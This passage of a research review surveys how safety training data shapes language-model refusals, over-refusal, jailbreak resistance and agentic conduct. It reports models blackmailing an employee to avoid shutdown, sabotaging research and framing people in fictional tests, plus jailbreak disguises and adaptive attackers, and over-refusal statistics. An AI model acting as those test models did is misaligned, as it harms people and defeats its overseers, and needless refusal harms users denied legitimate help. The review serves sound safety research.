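$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left[s^l(x,y_{\text{data}})-s^l(x,y_{\text{model}})\right],$$

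where $L$ is the number of layers. The developer keeps the candidates with the highest scores. For a question about defacing Mount Rushmore, the refusal in the dataset scored 0.14 and the model's own reply, which called the question "thought-provoking", scored −0.10. The gap of 0.24 put this example near the top of the ranking.

The second term, which subtracts the score of the model's own reply, improves the selection. When Zhang and colleagues ranked the Aegis examples only by how strongly the dataset's reply resembled a refusal, the average attack success rate of Llama-3-8B was 3.4 percent. Adding the second term lowered it to 0.7 percent.

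### Why the source of the safety data matters more

Zhang and colleagues compared DataRx with other methods on seven ordinary tasks, including math, medical questions, coding and translation. They added one safety example for every 100 task examples, or roughly 70 to 100 in all, from either Aegis or BeaverTails. The attack success rates, in percent, averaged over the seven tasks and three safety benchmarks, were:

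| Selection of safety data | Llama-3-8B, BeaverTails | Llama-3-8B, Aegis | Qwen2.5-7B, BeaverTails | Qwen2.5-7B, Aegis | Mistral-7B, BeaverTails | Mistral-7B, Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety data | 20.2 | 20.2 | 19.1 | 19.1 | 78.8 | 78.8 |
| Random | 59.2 | 7.5 | 50.1 | 13.8 | 88.3 | 37.8 |
| Longest replies | 50.2 | 53.7 | 56.7 | 57.3 | 86.4 | 83.1 |
| Rewritten in the style of the task | 20.5 | 6.1 | 17.7 | 9.6 | 72.6 | 30.1 |
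| Rewritten by the model itself | 21.5 | 12.2 | 35.4 | 20.7 | 82.2 | 39.9 |
| Behavior-aware sampling | 27.9 | 6.0 | 22.7 | 5.7 | 71.7 | 32.9 |
| DataRx | 13.7 | 4.3 | 12.3 | 4.6 | 62.4 | 30.0 |

DataRx has the lowest average in every column, but the choice of dataset mattered more than the selection method. Llama and Mistral were safer after training on a random sample of Aegis than on the examples DataRx selected from BeaverTails, and for Qwen the two were nearly equal.

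Adding a random sample of BeaverTails was worse than adding no safety data. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to bad examples, such as one of the lowest-ranked candidates, a request for ways to slip an insect into someone's food. The dataset's reply describes a friend who enjoys eating bugs and begins to suggest how to serve him a new one. The model's own reply was a refusal, so training on that example would replace a good response with a bad one.

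About a hundred BeaverTails examples nearly tripled Llama's failure rate across three benchmarks. Wrong examples did more damage here than in the earlier calculation with 1,000 kinds of request, where a wrong reply affected only its own kind. A model that generalizes from good refusals can also apply what it learns from bad replies to other kinds of request.

Zhang and colleagues also varied each safety dataset's share of the training data while training models on GSM8K, a set of math problems. Adding more BeaverTails data made the models less safe, although selecting examples with DataRx limited the damage. A small amount of Aegis data sharply reduced successful attacks, but a larger amount sometimes increased them again. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models overfitted to the particular risks in the selected examples, which would be a failure of coverage, but they did not test this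 explanation.

Behavior-aware sampling, which spread the examples over categories and used a classifier to keep only refusals, did not fully fix the problems with BeaverTails. With Llama, the attack success rate was still higher than with no safety data. Correcting the replies may work better than filtering them. Pham and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rewrite the replies to about 3,000 harmful BeaverTails prompts as refusals, for about 70 cents per version of the dataset. Models trained on samples of the rewritten data were consistently safer than models trained on random BeaverTails examples labeled "safe". At that price, developers have little reason to train on unchecked replies.

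### How refusals spread to harmless requests

In the GSM8K experiments, the settings that made models safer generally also made them refuse more of the safe prompts in XSTest. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) attributes this kind of over-refusal to cues that a model learns from harmful prompts. Some cues are harmful in themselves, such as a stated wish to hurt someone. Others are harmless words that appear in the same prompts. If refusals follow both kinds of cue in the training data, the model may learn to refuse any prompt that contains either.

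Suppose a training set contains 600 refusals and 20,000 general examples, and the word "kill" appears in 30 of the refused prompts and two of the general ones. A model that refused every prompt containing "kill" would be right 94 percent of the time. Doubling the general data would add perhaps two more harmless uses of the word and lower that figure only to 88 percent. Adding 30 questions about killing weeds or computer processes instead, with proper answers, would lower it to 48 percent, and the model would have to use the rest of the prompt to decide.

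Prompt coverage therefore has to include requests that a model should answer, especially those that resemble the ones it should refuse. The 20,000 Alpaca examples in the experiments by Bianchi and colleagues were nearly all benign, yet they did not prevent over-refusal. Behavior-aware sampling and DataRx worsen this gap in coverage in one respect, because both deliberately discard safety examples whose prompts the model should answer.

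Researchers have built several resources for this problem:

- XSTest contains 250 safe prompts with alarming words, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?", and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast.
- OR-Bench uses automatic generation to produce a much larger set of prompts that seem toxic but are benign.
- FalseReject supplies training data meant to help models judge such requests in context.

Recent small models refuse few benign prompts that look harmful, even before any further safety training. López-Ávila and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B refused 2.0 percent of the safe XSTest prompts. In *MOSAIC*, Dou and Yang (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 7.2 percent of the safe XSTest prompts and 4.7 percent of OR-Bench prompts. The benchmarks are therefore most useful for detecting damage from new training. XSTest is too small to detect slight changes, since two percentage points is only five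 prompts.

### Searching for a mixture under a fixed budget

Dou and Yang treated the proportions of the training set as something to search for. Their system, MOSAIC, had one million tokens of training data to allocate among three sources: multi-turn attacks with safe replies, benign requests that look harmful, and general instructions with checkable requirements, such as a word limit. The search ran for five rounds:

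1. The system drew a training set in the current proportions and fine-tuned a fresh copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on it.
2. It scored the result from 1 to 5 on safety, helpfulness with benign requests, and instruction following.
3. It broke the failures down by type, for example by how much pressure an attacker applied or whether an unhelpful reply was an open refusal or an evasion.
4. An AI agent read these results and chose new proportions, both among the three sources and within each of them.

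Starting from the same model each time meant that no round inherited the effects of earlier training. The scores were:

| Round | Attacks / benign / instructions | Safety | Benign requests | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | None | 2.76 | 4.67 | 3.43 |
| First | 50 / 30 / 20 | 3.23 | 3.64 | 3.53 |
| Second | 40 / 40 / 20 | 3.39 | 3.80 | 3.57 |
| Third | 35 / 45 / 20 | 4.46 | 4.33 | 3.70 |
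| Fourth | 35 / 45 / 20 | 3.97 | 4.30 | 3.58 |
| Fifth | 35 / 45 / 20 | 4.67 | 4.41 | 3.65 |

The best model used more data on benign requests that look harmful than on attacks, and the safety score was higher in the last three rounds than when attacks made up half of the data. Those three rounds used the same proportions but got different scores, so the proportions cannot explain all of the variation. Dou and Yang attribute it to which examples the agent selected from each source. In the fourth round, the agent concentrated on difficult benign prompts and the scores fell. In the fifth, it restored some simple attacks and the scores recovered. Each round had only one training run, so chance may account for part of the difference.

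They then compared the final model with one trained on a random million tokens from the same sources, using separate tests:

| Test (percent) | No training | Random mixture | Final MOSAIC mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, X-Teaming | 76.0 | 1.0 | 15.0 |
| Attack success, ActorAttack | 51.0 | 21.5 | 26.0 |
| Attack success, Crescendo | 91.0 | 17.0 | 63.0 |
| Over-refusal, XSTest | 7.2 | 18.0 | 5.2 |
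| Over-refusal, OKTest | 4.0 | 26.7 | 5.3 |
| Over-refusal, OR-Bench | 4.7 | 17.7 | 4.3 |
| Over-refusal, PHTest | 11.0 | 36.3 | 9.3 |
| Instruction following, IFEval | 74.7 | 47.3 | 78.2 |

The random mixture resisted all three attacks better but did worse at nearly everything else, so neither model is clearly better for every purpose. A developer worried mainly about multi-turn attacks would hesitate to release a model that Crescendo succeeds against 63 percent of the time.

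The comparison also doesn't show that an elaborate search was necessary. The pool of multi-turn attacks was much larger than the other two, so random sampling in proportion to pool size would have produced nearly 80 percent attack data. A person who simply put 45 percent of the budget into benign requests might have done as well as the agent. Dou and Yang acknowledge that they did not compare MOSAIC with simpler forms of search, and that the best mixture may differ for other models.

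Safety percentages are hard to interpret or compare across studies without knowing each model's starting point and what other data was used. The 3 percent from 2023 was a share of mostly general data for models with no previous safety training. The 1 percent in DataRx was meant to preserve a model's existing refusals. MOSAIC's 35 percent was a share of tokens in a set of mostly difficult cases.

### Refusing manipulation but answering political questions

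MOSAIC measured over-refusal on broad benchmarks. López-Ávila and colleagues studied the narrower boundary between political manipulation and factual questions about politics, and measured errors on both sides.

To cover politics broadly, the researchers divided it into subtopics and specific points, and had a language model write requests from the viewpoint of 38 kinds of people. They also controlled the length of the prompts. Without this control, prompt lengths followed the generator's defaults, and a model trained on that data refused fewer harmful prompts at every length. The gap was largest for prompts of two to eight words.

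Qwen3-8B then wrote its own refusals. The Escalate retries cut the share of harmful prompts with no acceptable refusal from 19.88 to 0.20 percent. After four passes of training on the Escalate refusals, the model refused 84.75 percent of harmful political prompts, up from 9.47 percent.

This model's unsafe responses on three general safety benchmarks fell from 26.26 to 0.14 percent, while its over-refusal on XSTest rose from 2 to 74 percent. It may have learned to refuse almost anything suspicious rather than to recognize harm in general.

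Results with benign data in the mixture support this interpretation. After 12 passes, averaged over two training runs, López-Ávila and colleagues measured these percentages:

| Training data | Harmful political prompts refused | Unsafe responses, general benchmarks | Safe XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals only | 83.6 | 0.2 | 70.0 |
| Refusals and the model's own benign replies | 76.0 | 20.6 | 3.0 |
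| Refusals, external benign replies and boundary data | 74.8 | 19.0 | 9.0 |

After benign examples taught the model not to refuse everything, most of the safety gain outside politics disappeared, but refusal of political manipulation fell much less. The comparison is not controlled, because the first row used refusals from Escalate and the others used refusals from single attempts, but the differences are large.

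### Which benign examples to add

López-Ávila and colleagues used the ordinary SFT loss for refusals, but for benign prompts they used a KL penalty that kept the model's predictions close to those of the original Qwen3-8B. The benign examples thus served mainly to preserve the model's existing behavior on such prompts.

They tried several kinds of benign data, including about 5,000 SafeChain examples with replies written by another model. They then replaced those replies with Qwen's own, after checking that Qwen's were not refusals. This reduced over-refusal on XSTest from 15.2 to 5.2 percent when the training refusals came from single attempts, and from 25.2 to 4.4 percent with the Graft method, which attaches generic refusals to the failed prompts. However, unsafe responses on the general benchmarks increased modestly.

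This appears to support the earlier evidence that replies in a model's own style do less damage. But the new replies were both self-written and checked, so either change could explain the result. Adding the same check to benign replies that Qwen had already written itself brought no significant further improvement, which suggests that the source of the replies mattered more than the check, though that comparison used different prompts. In the DataRx experiments, however, models trained on safety replies they had rewritten in their own words were less safe than models trained on a random sample of the original Aegis data. A model's own replies may therefore be good training data for benign requests but not for harmful ones, at least if its refusals are weak to begin with.

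Boundary pairs target a more local error. In one pair, the benign prompt asks what role the Australian Border Force played in the country's 2020 refugee policy, and the prompt to refuse asks for an argument that its enforcement of the policy was malicious. Adding about 5,000 benign prompts from such pairs to about 32,400 refusals changed the results on 1,539 new pairs as follows:

| | Without boundary data | With boundary data |
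|---|---|---|
| Benign side refused | 32.94% (507 prompts) | 4.16% (64 prompts) |
| Harmful side refused | 91.88% (1,414 prompts) | 87.72% (1,350 prompts) |

The model wrongly refused 443 fewer benign prompts and failed to refuse 64 more harmful ones. If both kinds of prompt are equally common in use, the change is worthwhile unless answering a harmful prompt is more than about seven times as bad as wrongly refusing a benign one. In most settings, factual questions probably outnumber requests for propaganda, which strengthens the case for the boundary data.

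A similar experiment with a second model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, changed refusal rates in the same direction but left a larger error. Refusals of benign requests fell from 82.0 to 28.7 percent, while refusals of harmful requests fell from 85.3 to 81.0 percent.

Boundary pairs did little to reduce refusals of other benign requests. In the matching experiment with Qwen, refusals on the benign side of the pairs fell from 53.0 to 4.6 percent, but over-refusal on XSTest stayed at 13.2 percent. To address this broader over-refusal, López-Ávila and colleagues generated 11,955 benign prompts of 18 types that sound dangerous, such as questions about morphine in a chemistry course or a political "attack" in a campaign. Training on these prompts sharply reduced over-refusal on XSTest. According to the paper's main text, unsafe responses on the general benchmarks also fell, but according to a figure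 caption they rose. An increase is more plausible, because training on refusals alone had already brought the rate close to zero.

Benign prompts therefore need to cover different kinds of request, just as harmful ones do. Training on borderline political questions taught the model little about harmless uses of "shoot", and a large set of general instructions may contain too few examples of either kind.

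### How far the political results reach

López-Ávila and colleagues caution that their datasets do not match well enough to isolate causes. The 19.88 percent figure comes from a later version of the data than the one they used to train the single-attempt model, and they kept no record of the prompts that the earlier version lost. The experiments therefore can't show what a model gains from training on the difficult fifth of the prompts. Most results also come from one training run. When they repeated a run with a different random seed, XSTest over-refusal changed by up to 8 percentage points. That change is small compared with the effect of the boundary data, but large enough to reverse some of the smaller differences.

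The same classifier, WildGuard, screened the training refusals and judged whether the finished models refused, so the models could have scored well by reproducing the kind of response WildGuard labels a refusal. The line between harmful and benign requests is also open to dispute. Many people would regard an essay condemning a border agency as legitimate political speech, and López-Ávila and colleagues describe where to draw the line as a choice to make openly for each deployment.

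López-Ávila and colleagues got worse results than ThinkSafe, which trained the same model on the model's own refusals of many kinds of harmful requests. According to the figures they cite, ThinkSafe's model gave unsafe responses 5.6 percent of the time on average across the same three benchmarks and refused only 1.2 percent of the safe XSTest prompts. The two studies may have used different subsets of prompts, but the model scored almost the same in both before this training. Training on political refusals and benign data left the unsafe rate near 20 percent, so a developer who wants a model to be safe in general still needs harmful prompts from many subjects.

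## Whether refusals carry over to unfamiliar requests

No training set can include every harmful request, so developers rely on models to refuse requests unlike those in the data. A request can be unfamiliar in its topic, wording, format or language, or because it builds up over a longer conversation. Training may prepare a model for one of these changes but not the others. In 2023, Wei and colleagues named one cause of jailbreaks "mismatched generalization", meaning that pretraining teaches a model to understand many kinds of input that its safety training never covers.

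### What a fair test requires

Researchers test whether refusals carry over by leaving one kind of request out of the training data and checking whether the model refuses it.

To test whether refusals carry over to a new topic, such as illegal drugs, the researcher removes every training example about it, including related examples filed under other headings. The researcher then tests the model with prompts about drugs written in the same plain style as the training prompts.

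To test whether refusals carry over to a new wording or format, the researcher keeps the topics the same and leaves a whole family of disguises, such as role play, out of the training data. Leaving out a few role-play prompts is not enough, because the model will have seen others like them. The model should also refuse the undisguised version of each request, because if it answers that too, the disguise did not cause the failure.

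To test whether refusals carry over to a new language, the researcher must keep refusals in that language out of the safety data, and native speakers should write or check the test prompts. The researcher also has to confirm that the model can answer ordinary questions in the language, since garbled replies would otherwise count as safe. To test longer conversations, the researcher trains the model on single messages and then tests it on the same harmful goals spread over several messages. A judge has to read the whole exchange because each reply may look harmless by itself.

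Each of these tests also needs benign prompts that are unfamiliar in the same way. López-Ávila and colleagues trained a model only on political refusals. It became much safer on other topics, but largely because it refused almost anything suspicious.

The researcher must also know what the model learned earlier. Most experiments start from a released chat model, and a topic missing from the new data may have been in the developer's own safety data. Gaikwad, for example, compared English prompts with their translations and found a gap between languages in a finished model, but did not establish which languages the safety data had covered.

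### New topics and new disguises at once

In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) tested topics and disguises together. Their dataset, Egida, contains 2,949 harmful requests on 27 topics. They disguised these requests in 18 attack styles, plus two more in which a language model rewrote the request. They then used DPO to train four chat models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. In each preference pair, the rejected reply was an unsafe one from the model being trained, and the preferred reply was a safe one that another model had written to the undisguised request.

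The full training sets contained 2,153 to 6,410 pairs, depending on the model, and lowered attack success by 10 to 30 percent (apparently percentage points). For three of the four models, most of the drop came within the first 2,000 pairs. Training cost about $3 for a small model and $20 for a large one at cloud prices.

The researchers held out both topics and styles. They grouped the 27 topics into nine broad ones, trained on six and tested on the other three: illegal weapons and substances, nonviolent crimes, and health. They trained on 11 attack styles and tested on nine others. Every disguised test prompt was therefore new in both respects:

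| | Attack styles in the training data | New attack styles |
|---|---|---|
| **Topics in the training data** | No transfer needed | Tests transfer to new styles |
| **New topics** | Tests transfer to new topics | Tests both together (Egida) |

If a model fails in the bottom right cell, either the topic or the style could be the cause. Breaking down the results only partly separates the two. Attack success differed little among the three new topics but considerably among the new styles, and the most effective style depended on the model. The effect of a new style may therefore be harder to predict than the effect of a new topic.

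The new topics also partly overlapped with the training topics. The training topics included bioterrorism and the test topics included bioweapons, so some test requests probably resembled training examples. All four models had also received safety training from their developers.

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues varied the number of training topics from one to six and the number of styles from one to 12. More variety sometimes lowered attack success, but not significantly, and the number of examples mattered more. Wu and colleagues found a much larger benefit from mixing disguises, but one of the disguises they trained on also appeared in a test. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues had kept their test styles out of training.

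The safety gains did not always come with more over-refusal. Refusals of benign prompts stayed fairly stable in three of the models but rose above 20 percent in Llama-3.1-70B after nearly 4,000 pairs. After training on 50,000 examples, Llama-3.1-8B refused up to 70 percent of the hardest benign prompts in OR-Bench, while Qwen-2.5-72B's refusal rate hardly changed.

### Teaching one refusal across rewordings

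In Egida, a plain request and all its disguised versions share the same preferred reply. The whole purpose of consistency training is to make a model respond to a disguised request as it would to the plain one.

Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, describe a version in which the model learns from its own replies. Suppose the plain request $x$ asks for a phishing script, and the disguised request $\tilde{x}$ asks for the same script as a scene in a film. Training needs two copies of the model, a student that changes and a teacher that stays frozen:

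1. The student reads the disguised request and writes a reply $y$.
2. The teacher reads the plain request and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of that reply.
3. Training changes the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

At each token, the difference is

$$\delta_t=\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t},\tilde{x})-\log\pi_T(y_t\mid y_{<t},x),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the student and $\pi_T$ the teacher. Averaged over replies that the student writes, it measures the KL divergence of the student from the teacher. If the student starts its reply with "Sure" 60 percent of the time, and the teacher would do so 0.1 percent of the time, $\delta_t$ for that token is about 6.4 and training makes "Sure" less likely. If the student starts with "I'm" 30 percent of the time and the teacher 90 percent, $\delta_t$ is about −1.1 and training makes "I'm" more likely.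 No one has to write a refusal, but the teacher must already refuse the plain request.

Han and colleagues trained three models on 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, each with a role-play or scenario disguise, and tested them on 100 other requests disguised in the same style. They compared the method with SFT, in which the teacher writes its refusals in advance and the student copies them. They also trained a separate attacking model against each finished model with reinforcement learning. This adaptive attacker had up to 40 attempts at each of 83 test requests. The percentages of requests on which an attack succeeded were:

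| Model | Attack | No training | SFT | On-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Fixed | 31.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B | Adaptive | 95 | 16.9 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Fixed | 37.8 | 4.1 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Adaptive | 100 | 12.0 | 1.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Fixed | 36.2 | 0 | 1.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Adaptive | 94 | 0 | 0 |

The two methods look almost equal against fixed prompts. The adaptive attacker still got past SFT on 14 of the 83 requests with Qwen3-4B and 10 with Qwen3-8B, so a test with fixed prompts would not have shown most of the difference.

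The cost to other abilities was larger than the paper's title suggests. The percentages below are for difficult science questions (GPQA), math problems (MATH-500) and instruction following (IFEval):

| Model | Training | GPQA | MATH-500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 40.9 | 89.2 | 84.3 |
| | SFT | 39.4 | 87.6 | 45.3 |
| | On-policy | 43.4 | 88.6 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 57.1 | 80.8 | 84.1 |
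| | SFT | 16.7 | 57.4 | 76.9 |
| | On-policy | 37.9 | 59.2 | 76.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | None | 62.6 | 90.6 | 74.1 |
| | SFT | 3.5 | 6.8 | 10.2 |
| | On-policy | 57.6 | 88.4 | 62.1 |

On-policy training usually did less damage than SFT, but Qwen3-8B still lost about 20 points in science and math, and all three models became worse at following instructions. SFT gave gpt-oss-20b a perfect safety score, but this means little because the trained model solved only 7 percent of math problems and probably couldn't write useful criminal instructions either.

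The two methods in the comparison also learned from very different amounts of text. For Qwen3-4B, SFT made five passes over one reply to each of the 100 prompts. On-policy training made 18 passes and generated eight new replies per prompt on each pass, about 14,400 in all. Part of on-policy training's advantage may come from the greater number and variety of replies.

Even so, the experiment suggests that learning an invariance could replace some prompt coverage. Suppose harmful requests come in 50 topics and 20 disguises. A model that memorizes needs examples of all 1,000 combinations. A model that already refuses plain requests on all 50 topics, and learns from a few examples to ignore each disguise, may need only 20 sets of pairs, one for each disguise. The feature-based measure of coverage allowed the same reduction for refusals about weapons and refusals in German.

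Han and colleagues' results support only part of this argument. Their models learned to ignore role play on 100 requests and then ignored it on others. The adaptive attacker also started from role-play examples, so the experiment provides little evidence about encoded text or other languages. A model could also get the same scores by refusing role play in general, which would make it less useful to novelists. A model should respond the same way to a reworded request only if the new wording leaves the correct answer unchanged.

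Han and colleagues ran a cleaner test of new topics, although it concerned safety warnings instead of refusals. In one example, a user asks for a snack recipe with whole cherry tomatoes for a 20-month-old. Only the teacher's instructions mention the choking hazard, so the student learns to raise it unprompted. After training the models on 5,616 such prompts, the researchers tested them on 5,681 prompts from entirely different safety domains. On-policy training did better than SFT with two of three models and equally well with the third. One model, Llama-3.1-8B, also became worse at handling benign questions, with its score falling from 0.89 to 0.81 out of 1.

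### How the training method shapes refusals

How far refusals carry over also depends on the training method. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three models that had only been through pretraining: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. They used SFT, SFT with written reasoning before each decision, and ORPO, a form of preference tuning that needs no reference model. They then tested the models on disguised prompts from WildJailbreak, on StrongREJECT requests in seven formats, and on the safe prompts in XSTest. Averaged over the three models, the percentages were:

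| Training | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Attack success, StrongREJECT | Over-refusal, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3 | 57.0 | 7.9 |
| SFT | 42.4 | 24.2 | 52.7 |
| SFT with reasoning | 40.2 | 6.3 | 22.5 |
| ORPO | 14.7 | 1.7 | 32.7 |

Adding reasoning to SFT cut both over-refusal and attack success on StrongREJECT, but it hardly helped on WildJailbreak. With Gemma, over-refusal was 0.8 percent with reasoning and 36 percent with ordinary SFT. Both SFT methods used the same 16,000 general prompts and 4,000 safety prompts, so the difference comes from the reasoning. ORPO's results are harder to interpret because it used a different set of 11,179 prompts, which may explain some of its lead.

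The methods also left different weaknesses. After ordinary SFT, Llama and Gemma were especially vulnerable to requests disguised in plain language, such as role play. Qwen resisted these better but remained vulnerable to encoded requests. A developer who tested only one type of disguise could therefore misjudge which model was safer.

Nguyen and colleagues compared the models' internal activity on 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts to see how the models computed refusals. The average difference between the two kinds gives a "refusal direction", and pushing a model's activity along it makes refusals more or less likely. In all three models, the directions from SFT and ORPO resembled each other more than either resembled the direction from SFT with reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, the signal peaked in the middle layers after SFT and ORPO but grew gradually after SFT with reasoning.

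Training on reasons therefore seems to change how a model arrives at a refusal as well as how it words one. Timing may explain part of the difference, since a model that reasons first has not yet started to refuse when its reply begins. Nguyen and colleagues link these internal patterns to each model's weaknesses, but they did not test whether changing the pattern would remove the weakness.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, provide indirect evidence that different kinds of refusal share some internal mechanisms. They trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six models. Classifiers trained to detect safety refusals also detected refusals caused by missing knowledge, with 80 to 86 percent accuracy. Classifiers trained on knowledge refusals detected safety refusals with only 58 to 63 percent accuracy, compared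 with 50 percent for guessing. This overlap could help refusals carry over from one harmful topic to another, but they did not test new harmful topics.

### Whether models refuse words or requests

According to the keyword-shortcut hypothesis, the easiest way for a model to reduce its training loss is to refuse whenever it detects alarming words, without working out what the user wants. If so, models would refuse benign requests that contain such words and answer harmful requests that avoid them.

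The evidence for the first prediction is strong. Kim and Kim attached a stock refusal only to training prompts with one chosen word. As with "shoot", compliance with benign prompts containing the chosen word fell, by 10 points for "drug", 12 for "steal" and 6 for "kill", though the drop for "kill" amounts to only three prompts. They also checked which words in 79 safe XSTest prompts most influenced the first token of the reply. These were meaningful parts of the request in 78 cases after training on reasons alone, but in only seven after training on a stock refusal followed by reasons. In 48 of the cases after the second kind of training, they were isolated risky words.

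Models can also pick up less obvious cues. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* found that the benign requests models refused were closer, in the models' internal representations, to the harmless parts of harmful training prompts than the requests they answered were.

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, measured how single words affect refusals in eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters. When they replaced one influential word in benign prompts that a model had refused with a harmless-sounding synonym, refusals fell by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing an unimportant word changed refusals by at most 2 points. When they added an unrelated alarming word to the end of 130 harmful prompts that all eight models had answered, refusals rose by 10 to 49 points. Some of the models' apparent caution about harmful requests therefore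 depends on vocabulary.

The second prediction has weaker support. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the most alarming word in harmful prompts that the models had refused, refusals fell by 8 to 23 points. The models still refused most of the prompts, and the average harmfulness of their replies rose by no more than 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method also could not be applied to the most explicit requests, because the key word in about a quarter of the prompts had no harmless-sounding synonym.

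In *Intent Laundering*, researchers removed alarming language from standard test prompts, and attack success rose sharply. They also changed the setting of many requests, so wording alone may not explain the increase. A preregistered experiment in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) varied harm and alarming wording separately and found that refusals depended mainly on actual harm and less on wording.

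Keyword matching alone therefore doesn't explain the refusals in these tests. The models appear to recognize harm and also to react to words that often accompany it. Zhang and colleagues did not establish that safety training creates this sensitivity, but Kim and Kim's experiment shows that stock refusals can strengthen it. To weaken it, developers could add harmful requests in ordinary language and benign requests with alarming words to the training data.

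## Whether safety training on a narrow set changes conduct elsewhere

A model working as an agent reads email, runs programs and makes decisions, so it may have opportunities to do harm that no user has requested. A training set of harmful requests and refusals contains no such situations, so training on it can protect against this kind of harm only if the effects extend well beyond the examples.

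In 2025, Anthropic published tests that put models in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI agent reads a company's email and learns that an employee named Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Models from several developers, including Anthropic's Claude 4, sometimes tried to blackmail him. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic looked for the cause and changed its training.

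### Gaps in safety data and habits from pretraining

Kutasov and colleagues considered whether the safety training had rewarded such behavior by accident, training for other abilities had produced it, or the safety data had a gap. They now think a gap was largely responsible, because the vast majority of Claude 4's safety data was ordinary chat without tools. They hypothesize that when safety data doesn't cover a situation, a model reverts to habits from pretraining, treating the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continuing as an AI in such a story would. Many science-fiction AIs behave badly. In the earlier calculation with 1,000 kinds of request, these habits would determine the fallback failure rate $f$.

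Two results support the hypothesis. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a randomly chosen name instead of "Claude". This suggests that safety training may have tied good conduct partly to the Claude character. The researchers also trained a base model, which has had only pretraining, on 14 million tokens of fictional stories about well-behaved AIs and then on generic chats. The resulting model misbehaved significantly less than one trained on the chats alone, although the stories did not target blackmail or the other behaviors tested.

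The evidence against the other two causes is weaker. Kutasov and colleagues point out that models became better behaved during reinforcement learning, even without special preparation. But those runs used only environments meant to teach harmlessness, so they do not show whether training in coding or mathematics had contributed to the problem. The stories might also have helped regardless of the original cause.

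### Better replies to the same scenarios

The researchers first tried training on situations like the tests. Claude generated tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as sabotaging a rival system. A judge model kept only the transcripts in which the AI did not act unethically. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of these transcripts lowered its average rate of misaligned actions only from 22 to 15 percent across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

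The researchers then generated new replies by giving the model extra instructions to think about its role, act openly, respect established rules and leave final decisions to people. They removed these instructions before training. The new replies discussed the ethics of the situation instead of just passing up the chance to misbehave. In one, the AI recognizes that changing its performance data would be falsification, and decides to document the company's unfair evaluation and raise the matter through proper channels. Training on the best version of these replies lowered the rate to about 3 percent.

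This is one of the cleaner tests of response quality, because both sets used the same kind of scenarios and the AI took the right action in both. Repeating some of the comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in every set gave similar results, so the amount of data does not explain the difference. The model's separate thinking mode was off, so the reasoning was in the visible reply.

Filtering could not achieve the same thing. Selecting replies with the preference model from Anthropic's ordinary training gave worse results than using the simple judge. The researchers suspect that the preference model, like Claude at the time, was a poor judge of proper conduct in these situations.

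### Advice to people who face a dilemma

Training on near copies of a test can fix the test result without fixing the wider problem. So Kutasov and colleagues also built a dataset in which the user, not the AI, faces the dilemma. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight. The user asks for advice, and the AI only has to give a thoughtful answer.

Claude wrote the data in several passes. It drafted a user's question based on a section of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and then revised the question. It answered under instructions to follow the constitution, and finally rewrote the answer with the relevant section in front of it. The results for Claude Sonnet 4 were:

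| Training data | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|
| No further training | 22% |
| Near-test scenarios, ordinary replies (30M tokens) | 15% |
| Near-test scenarios, better-reasoned replies (about 30M tokens) | about 3% |
| Near-test scenarios, better-reasoned replies (85M tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice (3M tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice, without rewriting the questions | 2% |
| Advice, without rewriting the answers | 19% |

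Three million tokens of advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of near-test scenarios. Like the small curated refusal sets, the advice data depended on careful replies. Training had almost no effect without the final rewrite of the answers, while skipping the revision of the questions made a difference within the margin of error. Both versions of the questions started from the same range of topics, so this second comparison tests only their polish and does not measure the value of prompt coverage.

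The 28-fold saving also overstates the advantage of advice as a subject, because the advice answers were rewritten before training and the near-test replies were not. Without rewriting, the advice data left the rate at 19 percent, whereas near-test replies written under broadly similar instructions lowered it to about 3 percent, though with about ten times as many tokens. Rewriting the near-test replies in the same way might have closed much of the gap. The 28-fold figure also counts only training tokens and leaves out the work of producing the data.

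The better argument for the advice data is that it improved behavior in a wider range of situations. In a separate automated audit covering many kinds of misbehavior, the model trained on advice did best overall, ahead of the models trained on either amount of near-test data. Anthropic's released models fit this pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on near-test scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on near-test scenarios. The released models also differed in other ways, so the audit of the experimental models is stronger evidence.

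### Documents, stories and unused tools

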